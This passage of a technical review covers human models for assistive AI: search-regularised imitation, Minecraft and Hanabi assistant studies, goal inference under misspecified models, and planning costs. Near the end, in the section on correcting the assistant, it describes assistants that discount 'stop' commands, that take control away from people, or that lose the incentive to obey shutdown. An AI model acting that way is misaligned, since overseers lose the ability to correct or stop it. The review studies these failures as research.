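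where $Q$ is the value that the search finds for the action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the Boltzmann formula with the clone's habits multiplied in. Suppose the clone gives waiting a probability of 0.6 and placing the next block 0.4, and placing the block is worth 1 more. With $\lambda = 5$, the chance of placing it rises to 0.45, with $\lambda = 1$ to 0.64, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ to 0.99.

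When the search is a Monte Carlo tree search, a parameter called $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ does the work of $\lambda$. Each simulation follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{PUCT}}\;\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried the action. The second term favours actions that the clone considers likely and fades as the search tries them. The final probabilities are proportional to the counts, so a large $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ keeps them close to the clone and a small one lets reward decide.

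In chess and Go, the search improved both strength and prediction. A clone of chess players rated about 1900 picked their actual move 53.2% of the time alone and 54.3% with 50 simulations of search. For players rated about 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, which makes sense if stronger players plan further ahead. Too much weight on reward reversed the gain in prediction. But with many settings of $c_{\text{PUCT}}$, the search both improved prediction and beat the clone alone, in some cases winning over 90% of games.

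In Minecraft, a model that did better on one of the two goals did not always do better on the other. Laidlaw and colleagues scored the models on how well they predicted the people's recorded actions, using recordings held out from training for the clones and piKL models. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
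|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
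| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone trained on all sessions predicted people best, whether they worked alone or with an assistant. The reward-based models predicted them worst and built far too fast. PPO scored worse than a model that gives equal probability to all 20,000 actions, because it often gave high probability to actions people didn't take.

After ten minutes, the best predictor had finished only half as much of the house as real people had, probably because its small errors compounded. piKL was slightly less accurate at predicting people working alone (1.98 against 1.89) but built at close to the human pace. The accuracy gap was larger for people who had an assistant, perhaps because piKL's search assumed that the other player would do nothing, a poor assumption when that player is an experienced builder.

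Lowering $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ made the human model build faster but predict people less accurately. At 50, the model trained on all sessions had cross-entropies of 1.91 and 2.08 and finished 65% of the house in ten minutes. The clone finished 41% and was barely more accurate at predicting people building alone. At 10, the cross-entropies rose to 2.28 and 2.61, and the model finished 82%, slightly more than people did. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise.

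They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and ran a cross-play test. Each assistant was paired with human models other than the one it had trained with, for 100 games each. They measured how much of the house each pair finished and how many blocks the human model had to place or break. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall on both measures, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero did worst. So cross-entropy correctly showed which human models were worst for training an assistant, but not which were best.

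Laidlaw and colleagues don't isolate the cause of piKL's lead, but pace is a plausible one. The clones left much of each house unbuilt, so training with them would have given an assistant few examples of how people finish a house. The comparison also somewhat favours piKL, since three of the eight models were piKL models, and an assistant trained with one of them was tested partly with similar models. The cross-entropies come from only five people, so the gap of 0.09 between the two best models might disappear in a larger sample.

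An older cross-play test in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) also showed the risk of assuming too much competence. Its simulated people were still learning which of several options gave the best rewards while an assistant tried to help them. Assistants that modelled this learning, even with the wrong learning rule, generally did better than those that assumed a nearly optimal person. But one kind of learner got useful help only from an assistant with exactly the right model.

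### What real people have tested

Of the eight Minecraft assistants, only the one trained with piKL on all sessions was tested with real people. After a practice round, each of the 16 participants built their house under four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with a second AI assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. Nobody told them which partner was which.

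Participants had to place and remove significantly fewer blocks with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, because it would remove the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two.

This is good evidence that the whole method works, but it can't confirm the ranking of the human models. The second AI assistant was not one of the eight, and its training method was also different. The study doesn't rule out that an assistant trained with the best-predicting clone would have done just as well.

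A simulation from the same work shows the difference between prediction and help more clearly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, then let it take that action whenever it was confident, as autocomplete does for programmers. Over 1,000 houses, this reduced the simulated builder's work from 245 placements and removals to 240, while the piKL-trained assistant reduced it to 179. The best help in a shared task is often to do something the person isn't about to do, so taking the predicted action can waste effort even when the prediction is correct.

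People have compared a piKL-based partner with one trained on a plain clone by playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by two problems with training an assistant as a best response to a clone. The clone plays worse than many of the people it imitates, so the assistant never learns to work with a strong partner. The assistant may also learn odd moves that make the clone play slightly better but baffle a human partner.

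Their method changes three things. It trains the assistant with piKL models of several skill levels, which scored between 21.8 and 22.7 when playing with themselves, compared with 19.7 for the plain clone. During training it also keeps the assistant itself close to human habits, by choosing the action with the highest

$$Q(h,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid h),$$

so that when two moves are almost equally good, the assistant makes the one a person would be likelier to make. Finally, the assistant searches during the game, to avoid serious mistakes in positions unlike those it trained on.

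Over repeated play, expert players did better with this assistant than with a best response to the plain clone. The result agrees with the Minecraft ranking, and this time the test used people. However, the new assistant had all three changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better human model alone. The second change is useful by itself, because an assistant that behaves in familiar ways is less likely to provoke reactions that its human model can't predict.

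### Accuracy where the interaction depends on it

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving*, argue that finding out where a human model's errors matter is a research problem in its own right. They judge an interaction by its safety, its performance and the person's satisfaction, and propose that the more these outcomes depend on a part of the model, the more accurate that part needs to be.

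Two household robots needed different models of people. One made tea with a person and needed an accurate model of how people interpret a robot's movements, because the work was efficient when the person understood those movements quickly. A model of how people move their arms would have added nothing, because the person could adjust their own movements. For the other robot, which handed over dishes from a rack, a model of arm movements was essential.

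The model's purpose also matters. An automated car can learn to follow traffic smoothly from a model that only keeps speeds and gaps within normal human ranges. But if the car uses the same model to predict the driver in front, the model must also include the occasional late reaction and sudden braking, or the car won't keep enough distance. Leaving these out would barely raise the model's cross-entropy. If a driver brakes hard on one step in 10,000 and the model assigns this a probability of one in a million, cross-entropy rises by less than 0.0005 nats per step.

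A model of merging or changing lanes needs still more, such as drivers who signal, respond to others' signals and stick to a goal. Markkula and Dogar present their list of requirements as a hypothesis to test. They suggest asking how much one aspect of behaviour could be simplified before the interaction turned out differently, then checking by removing that aspect from the model. The effort should depend on the stakes, since a poor model in a car could kill someone, while one in a domestic robot might just make the robot annoying.

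They also warn that a network trained on recordings may capture everything that matters, but the training doesn't reveal what that is, so a designer can't tell whether the network is good enough. Their article gives reasoning and examples but no new experiment. Still, the Overcooked clone that predicted "wait" too often fits the warning well, because its cross-entropy was almost the same as that of a far more useful model.

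Dann and colleagues propose to automate the search for sensitive places. Training becomes a contest in which one player looks for the policy whose return the simulator misjudges most, and the other corrects the simulator there:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})\right|.$$

Here $M$ is the real environment, $\hat{M}$ is the simulator and $V_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. In simulated control tasks, this method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It would be harder to use for a human model, because real people would have to spend time with assistants chosen because they behave in ways the model can't handle.

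### Can simulated people pick the best algorithm?

Researchers also use human models to decide which learning algorithm to develop further, before any real person tries it. The model only has to produce the same ranking of algorithms as real people would. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues tested this in *Q-OIL* (2026) for robots that learn while a person watches and takes over the controls when something goes wrong.

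The researchers first recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. People took over when the robot's progress had stalled. Its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times, whereas earlier simulated supervisors stepped in whenever the current action was poor. The team therefore built a supervisor that estimates how close the robot is to success and compares this with the estimate from $k$ steps earlier. If the improvement is smaller than a threshold $\delta$, the supervisor takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. The team chose $k$ and $\delta$ to fit the recordings and set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from how often people took over.

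This model predicts takeovers poorly. On held-out recordings it caught 61% of them, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted were real. The older rule, based on the quality of the current action, caught 45%, and 11% of the takeovers it predicted were real. Takeovers happened on only about 8% of steps, so a model that never predicted one would have been right about 92% of the time but useless as a supervisor. The researchers therefore tuned their model on a score that combines the share of takeovers caught with the share of predicted takeovers that were real, instead of on accuracy.

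Four people then supervised six learning algorithms on two of the tasks, and the team ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking as the real people (a rank correlation of 1.0). Supervisors that took over at random, or in response to poor actions, produced rankings that matched less closely, so the choice of supervisor could change a researcher's conclusions. For example, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections directly, looked better with the action-based supervisor than with real people.

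A perfect match among six algorithms is unlikely to be pure luck, since there are 720 possible orders, but it is fragile. Two of the algorithms learned almost nothing from the real supervisors in the time allowed, so their relative order may mean little. Two others were versions of the team's own new method. Swapping one neighbouring pair would have reduced the correlation to 0.94, and with four people and two tasks, another group might well have produced a slightly different order.

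The most accurate of the three simulated supervisors was also the best at ranking, so in this case better prediction went with greater usefulness. But the predictions didn't have to be good in absolute terms. Although the model was wrong about most individual takeovers, it provided help at roughly the right times, when the robot was stuck, and the algorithms' success may have depended on that timing.

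## What a wrong human model does to goal inference

If an assistant's human model is wrong, good evidence about a person's goal can lead the assistant to the wrong goal.

### The closed café

Suppose someone wants either a coffee or a book, with equal odds, and walks towards a café that closed last week. The assistant knows about the closure. If it assumes that the person knows too, it gives the walk a probability of 0.1 under "coffee" and 0.5 under "book", since there is a bookshop on the same street. By Bayes' rule, its belief in coffee falls to

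$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17,$$

and it starts looking up novels. If it allows for a false belief, as a model of a forgetful person does, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The belief in coffee then rises to 0.64, and the assistant can suggest another café.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't correct the error. If the person makes three moves like this and the wrong model gives each one the same probabilities, the inferred probability that the person wants coffee drops below 1%.

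An assistant that doesn't know whether the person has heard about the closure can consider both possibilities. If it thinks them equally likely, the walk has a probability of 0.5 under "coffee", the same as under "book", so its belief about the goal doesn't change. But if the person does want coffee, there is now a 90% chance that they don't know the café has closed, so it would be sensible to tell them.

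When a model leaves out something that affects behaviour, goal inference mistakes its effects for part of the person's goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. For example, someone who never takes the direct bus because they haven't heard of it will seem to dislike buses. Assuming that they dislike buses predicts their usual journeys well, but it leads to bad advice once they find out about the direct bus.

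### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

Economists who infer preferences from a series of choices have the same difficulty as researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer a reward from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields usually start by assuming that people choose rationally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

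They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases, so $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows the policy perfectly but sees neither $p$ nor $R$. Now define a mirror-image planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If the planner $p$ is perfectly rational, the first pair describes someone who pursues the reward $R$ flawlessly, and the second describes someone who wants the exact opposite and always makes the worst possible choice. Both act identically in every situation, so observing their behaviour can't tell them apart. Any reward fits the policy, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. Whatever an assistant does, its loss under some of these rewards would be at least half of the worst possible loss.

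The second pair sounds absurd, but opposite goals can also explain the same action when nobody is behaving perversely. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated that his cards are probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that his cards are better.

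Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to infer their goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that reproduces the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe them as wanting nothing and acting out of habit, or as wanting to do exactly what they do at every moment. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror-image pair is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only adds two minus signs.

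The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by examples, and program length depends on the programming language. The mirror-image argument is stronger because it needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little length. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to learn a person's goals and biases together from the same records. Further assumptions might make it possible to learn the goals, and people evidently make such assumptions when they judge each other's motives.

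### What restores identification

The usual remedy is to fix the planner, for example by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains how much a complete record of behaviour then reveals. It determines the reward except for an added term of the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ gives each state an arbitrary number. This amounts to a bonus for entering a state and a matching deduction for leaving it. The two cancel over time, so the addition doesn't change which plans are best.

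Assuming a particular planner does not show that it is the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy giving every action some probability fits the maximum-entropy model (a close relative of the Boltzmann model) for some reward. So in the café example, the method will return a precise reward whether or not the person knows about the closure, and that reward may not be the one they care about.

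Extra evidence can replace some of the assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, which can reveal a person's biases just as it can reveal $\beta$. This works only if the person has the same biases on tasks where the reward is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how a decision was made. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she calculated the odds or judged Bob's confidence, though someone would still have to work out what its variables stood for.

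Asking the person is easier, but it also requires an assumption, because an answer is also behaviour. An assistant learns from "I'd like a coffee" only if it expects people to say this more often when they want one, which is a mild and usually safe assumption.

### How much a small error matters

No human model is exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in the worst case it does not, but they also found conditions that guarantee the inferred goal will be nearly correct.

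In a worst-case example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden parameter $\theta$ makes low numbers better when it is near 0 and high numbers better when it is near 1. The person behaves exactly as the assistant expects unless $\theta$ is almost 0, in which case they greatly overrate a narrow range of numbers next to 1. This range can be so narrow that the assistant's model of the person is almost perfect overall. But if the person then picks 1, the assistant infers that $\theta$ is near 1, which is the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions that the assistant observes.

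The reassuring result limits the average error. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the model's error at the true goal, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the situations the person gets into.

With unlimited data, the assistant picks the $\tilde\theta$ with the lowest cross-entropy on the person's actions. Because cross-entropy is the person's unpredictability plus the model's error, it is at most $D$ higher at $\theta^*$ than at $\tilde\theta$. The bound also assumes that cross-entropy rises by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance as $\theta$ moves away from $\tilde\theta$, so the squared distance between $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ is at most $2D/c$.

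The constant $c$ is large when people with different goals behave very differently. If $D$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 2, the inferred parameter is typically within 0.1 of the truth. If $c$ is 0.02 and $D$ is unchanged, the limit on the error is 1, which excludes no values of a parameter that runs from 0 to 1.

The formal condition behind $c$ is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ increases must not become more attractive again as $\theta$ increases further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, because going up is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

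In all of the paper's experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, which supports the optimistic result. In three small gridworlds, an assistant had to infer the value of a distant goal from the actions of a simulated person who could also settle for a nearer, smaller reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated people discounted the future too steeply, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the game.

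Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a clone on these games to stand in for a real player. They then changed the assistant's model in steps from a near-optimal player to the clone, and its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is encouraging, but every step moved the model directly towards the clone. In practice, a designer doesn't know the right model, and fixing one bias could make the effect of another worse. The assistant also had only one unknown number to infer in each task.

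### Which mismatches are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allow any reward function and assume the assistant has unlimited data. They work out which errors in the human model still let the assistant infer a reward that has the same best policies as the true one, or that ranks all policies the same way.

| Error in the human model | Guarantee for the inferred reward |
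|---|---|
| Boltzmann model with the wrong $\beta$ | Same ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann model, but the person only takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Same best policies |
| Model of a perfectly optimal person, who in fact makes mistakes | None |
| Wrong discount factor, or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to | None |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless here because it only rescales the reward. When the assistant has few observations and a fixed list of goals, a wrong $\beta$ still makes it too confident or too cautious, as in the earlier example with two actions. The scale also matters when the assistant weighs the inferred reward against something else, such as how much a question would annoy the user.

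The closed café belongs in the last row of the table, because the person and the assistant expect the walk to lead to different outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can reach about 0.5, where the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

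A small error in an assistant's model of a person can cause a large error in the goals it infers. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a loan that provides 90 now and requires repaying 100 at the next step is worth $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$, so a Boltzmann-rational person accepts it half the time. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the loan at −1, so to explain the acceptance rate it has to infer that the person gets 1 unit of enjoyment from borrowing. If the amounts are 1,000 times larger, it infers 1,000 units, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

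Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. A very small reward and its negative are close together by that measure, even though they make opposite actions optimal. But Skalse and Abate's own measure ignores the size of a reward, so getting a trivial preference backwards counts as a complete failure.

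The two sets of results are compatible because the studies considered different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues' assistants had to infer one number, such as the position of a landing pad, and no value of that number could represent a strange taste for loans. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, including strange ones. They acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. An assistant that chooses from a short list of sensible goals is therefore much less vulnerable to small modelling errors than one that learns a reward from scratch, but only if the person's real goal is on the list.

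How much a wrong human model matters also depends on the assistant's purpose. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If the aim is to suggest routes that people like to take, the learned reward can fail to separate tastes, habits and false beliefs without doing much harm.

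### When irrational behaviour reveals more

If the assistant knows a person's bias, the bias can make their goal easier to infer. A perfectly rational person always takes the larger of two rewards, however small the difference. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the rewards are close, so the assistant can infer how strongly they prefer the larger reward from how often they choose the smaller one.

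Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people who had specific planning biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead, being too optimistic or overestimating their control. In small random environments, all but one of the biases had some strength at which an assistant with the correct model learned more from the biased person than from a rational one. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

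The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward was. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead tried to overtake, even by leaving the road, if their reward gave enough weight to speed.

| Driver's planning horizon | Typical probability the assistant gave to the true reward |
|---|---|
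| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

Guessing would also have given 25%, so the assistant learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest ahead.

The same biases made goal inference much worse when the assistant had the wrong model of the person. Assistants that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs about the person's goals than they had before seeing any behaviour. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann assistant concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

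In many cases, an assistant given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, was better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several, and a designer may not know which of them matter.

### People who avoid risk

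Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested a model of one well-known bias with real people and a robot arm. Participants stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points.

The unstable tower has an expected reward of 21 and the stable tower 20, so the Boltzmann model gives the unstable tower a probability of at least one half for any $\beta$. But 84% of online participants and 75% of those in the laboratory chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues' alternative uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. It replaces a gain $R$ with $R^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so that large gains count for less than their full value. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and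 undistorted probabilities, the stable tower is worth $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ and the unstable one $0.2 \times \sqrt{105} \approx 2.0$.

The difference affected how well the robot helped. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), an earlier version of the study, a robot with the Boltzmann model predicted that the person would build the unstable tower, got in their way and had to replan. Participants finished faster with the robot that allowed for risk aversion, and preferred working with it.

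The bias is strongest when the options are close in value. In a separate study, drivers approaching a yellow light could speed up and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning a rental car late. Most stopped even when the light would turn red only 5% of the time and speeding up was the better bet. When one option was clearly better, they chose it 93% of the time. The risk-aware model predicted the drivers' choices more accurately overall, but it has several more parameters, which make it easier to fit to the data.

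Kwon and colleagues' robot already knew how many points each tower was worth. An assistant that had to infer those values with the Boltzmann model would conclude that people like stable towers for their own sake. If someone glued the cups together so that neither tower could fall, the assistant would still help build the 20-point tower, even though the person would now want the 105-point one.

### Correcting the assistant

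An assistant that keeps working with someone has chances to correct a wrong inference. Suppose the probability it assigns to "coffee" as the person's goal has fallen to 0.17, it offers a novel, and the person replies that they want a coffee. If that reply has a probability of 0.9 under "coffee" and 0.02 under "book", the probability of "coffee" rises to 0.9. The reply corrects the assistant's inference about the goal, even though the assistant is still wrong about what the person knows.

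Such corrections are a main attraction of assistance games, because an assistant that is unsure of the goal has a reason to heed them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. But they also studied how the robot's performance suffers when it misjudges how rational people are or what they care about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. The assistant has to interpret a correction with the same human model that caused the mistake, and this can go wrong in two ways.

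*The true goal has zero probability.* Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose the person on the way to the café is going to meet a friend outside it, but the assistant considers only coffee and books. It gives coffee a probability of 0.64 and suggests another café. The person declines, which has a probability of 0.1 if the goal is coffee and 0.9 if it is a book, so the probability of coffee falls to 0.17. The assistant then suggests a bookshop, and the person declines again. This refusal has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is coffee and 0.1 if it is a book, so the probability of coffee returns to 0.64 and the assistant would suggest a café again. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the general point that an assistance game still relies on a fixed model of human preferences, even when that model includes uncertainty.

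*The assistant discounts corrections.* Suppose an assistant is 95% sure it is doing the right thing, and the person tells it to stop. If it expects people to say "stop" with probability 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.05 when it is right, its confidence falls to 51%. If it thinks this person is easily confused, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.4, and its confidence falls only to 94%. The person would then have to say "stop" 14 times to bring that confidence below 50%. If the two probabilities were equal, corrections would have no effect. The literal robot in Lazarski and Fisac's block game had a similar problem, since neither of the person's possible moves could make it build the less likely shape.

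Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse possibility, where an assistant models someone as bad at pursuing their own goals and so predicts that taking control away from them would serve those goals better.

Shutdown commands are corrections too, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which errors in the assistant's reward model remove its incentive to obey them. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an assistant of this kind will shut down when it should. These include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows everything the person has observed. Real people and assistants will often fail to meet both conditions.

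The assistant can guard against this by checking how well any of its candidate goals explains what the person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes this for robot arms that learn from demonstrations and from people pushing them. If no goal explains the person's input well, the robot should rely less on what it infers from that input. In the café example, the two refusals together have a probability of only 0.09 under either goal, which suggests that something is missing from the list. The check is much less useful when the model predicts the person well but attributes their actions to the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image pair would pass it every time, because its predictions are exactly as good as the true pair's.

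## What computing cost buys, and when to switch models

A designer can run computation before the assistant meets the person or while the person is waiting. The designer collects data and trains the human model and the assistant once, beforehand. At every decision, the assistant has to query the human model and plan with its belief about the goal, and with some models it also has to work out what the person expects it to do.

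Training happens once, so even a large amount of computation can be small per use. Suh and colleagues used about 600 hours of graphics-card time to train each assistant, which would come to about 0.2 seconds per message if the assistant answered ten million messages. A search that added two seconds to every reply would use about ten times as much computation, and users would notice the delay.

An assistant that adapts to an individual has to repeat some computation that it could otherwise do once. Fern and colleagues could solve the planning problem for each goal before anyone used their assistant, but every update to its model of the person made those solutions out of date. This is why their door-opening assistant took much longer per decision when it kept updating its model than when it used a fixed default one.

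### Why exact planning is intractable

When an assistant knows the goal, it needs only one action for each state. When the goal is hidden, it needs a plan that branches on everything the person might do. Suppose the assistant and the person each have two possible actions. A three-step plan specifies one action for the first step, two for the second (one for each thing the person might have done) and four for the third. That is seven choices, so there are $2^7 = 128$ plans. With five steps there are 31 choices and about two billion plans, and with ten steps about $10^{308}$ plans. Good algorithms discard most of these plans early, but in the worst case too many remain.

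Planning takes polynomial time when the state is fully visible, but *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) proved that it is PSPACE-complete when part of the state is hidden. The paper also showed that, even with unlimited precomputation, there is most likely no way to store an optimal policy compactly and look up each decision quickly. A designer therefore can't count on doing all the computation for exact planning during training.

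The person in the model can make planning hard. For general POMDPs, removing all chance from the world makes planning easier (NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete). Fern and colleagues showed that removing chance doesn't help when the person's goal is hidden, because the person's unpredictable choices can take its place.

Some real tasks are small enough to solve exactly. Fern and colleagues mention COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. It has a single known goal and 1,280 states, and the only hidden variable is whether the person is responsive.

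### When a short-sighted assistant is enough

Fern and colleagues also identified a type of task in which an assistant can do well without looking ahead. The assistant makes one suggestion before each of the person's actions. The person is competent, accepts any suggestion that suits their goal, and loses nothing by ignoring a bad one. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, and makes the suggestion that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

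Each rejected suggestion at least halves the total probability of the goals still on the list. If the true goal $g$ starts with probability $P(g)$, the person can therefore reject at most $\log_2 \left(1/P(g)\right)$ suggestions. With eight equally likely goals the limit is three, and with 226 equally likely folders it is seven. The average number of rejections is at most the entropy of the goal distribution.

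Sometimes more computation can't improve on this. In one of the paper's examples, the person turns left or right at each fork on the way to one of $|G|$ equally likely goals, and every assistant guesses wrong half the time, however much it computes. If the person always takes the same action for a given state and goal, the short-sighted rule is optimal. These guarantees depend on the person accepting good suggestions, but the travellers in De Peuter and Kaski's simulations often didn't accept them.

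To test how much deeper search helps, Fern and colleagues simulated users with policies learned from their participants. The search looked up to three levels ahead and sampled one or two possible outcomes for each action. They used the door-opening task and a task in which the assistant helped to prepare one of eight recipes.

| Search | Doors: actions saved | Doors: seconds per decision | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per decision |
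|---|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 54.3% | 0.031 | 63.8% | 0.013 |
| Depth 2, one sample | 58.8% | 0.097 | 62.8% | 0.054 |
| Depth 2, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.190 |
| Depth 3, one sample | 60.0% | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.170 |
| Depth 3, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 0.995 |

In the door task, the deepest search saved another eight percentage points of the person's actions but took 84 times as long. More than half of that gain came from the first increase in search, which only tripled the time. In the kitchen task, none of the extra search produced a significant gain. The door result is also somewhat optimistic, because the search could sample from the exact policy the simulated user followed.

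Planning methods that need little computation can fail in different ways. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* compared two of them in puzzles about keys and locked doors. One, QMDP, averages each action's value over the possible goals, a shortcut Fern and colleagues also used. The other draws a single goal at random from the assistant's belief and acts as if that goal were certain. QMDP was safer when the quickest plan for the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, because it kept both reachable. But in the one puzzle where the assistant inferred the goal badly, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped because it drew the right goal by chance.

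### What a richer human model adds to the cost

With the QMDP shortcut, computation grows in proportion to the number of combinations of goal and bias, and it grows further if the bias changes from moment to moment. In Zhu and colleagues' model of a forgetful person, the assistant has to track what the person might remember. If the person has seen ten things and may have forgotten any of them, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of remembered things for each combination of goal and forgetting rate. The assistant also has more actions to choose from, since it could remind the person of any of the ten. And each simulated future takes a lot of computation, because it has to include the person forgetting, forming new beliefs and acting on them.

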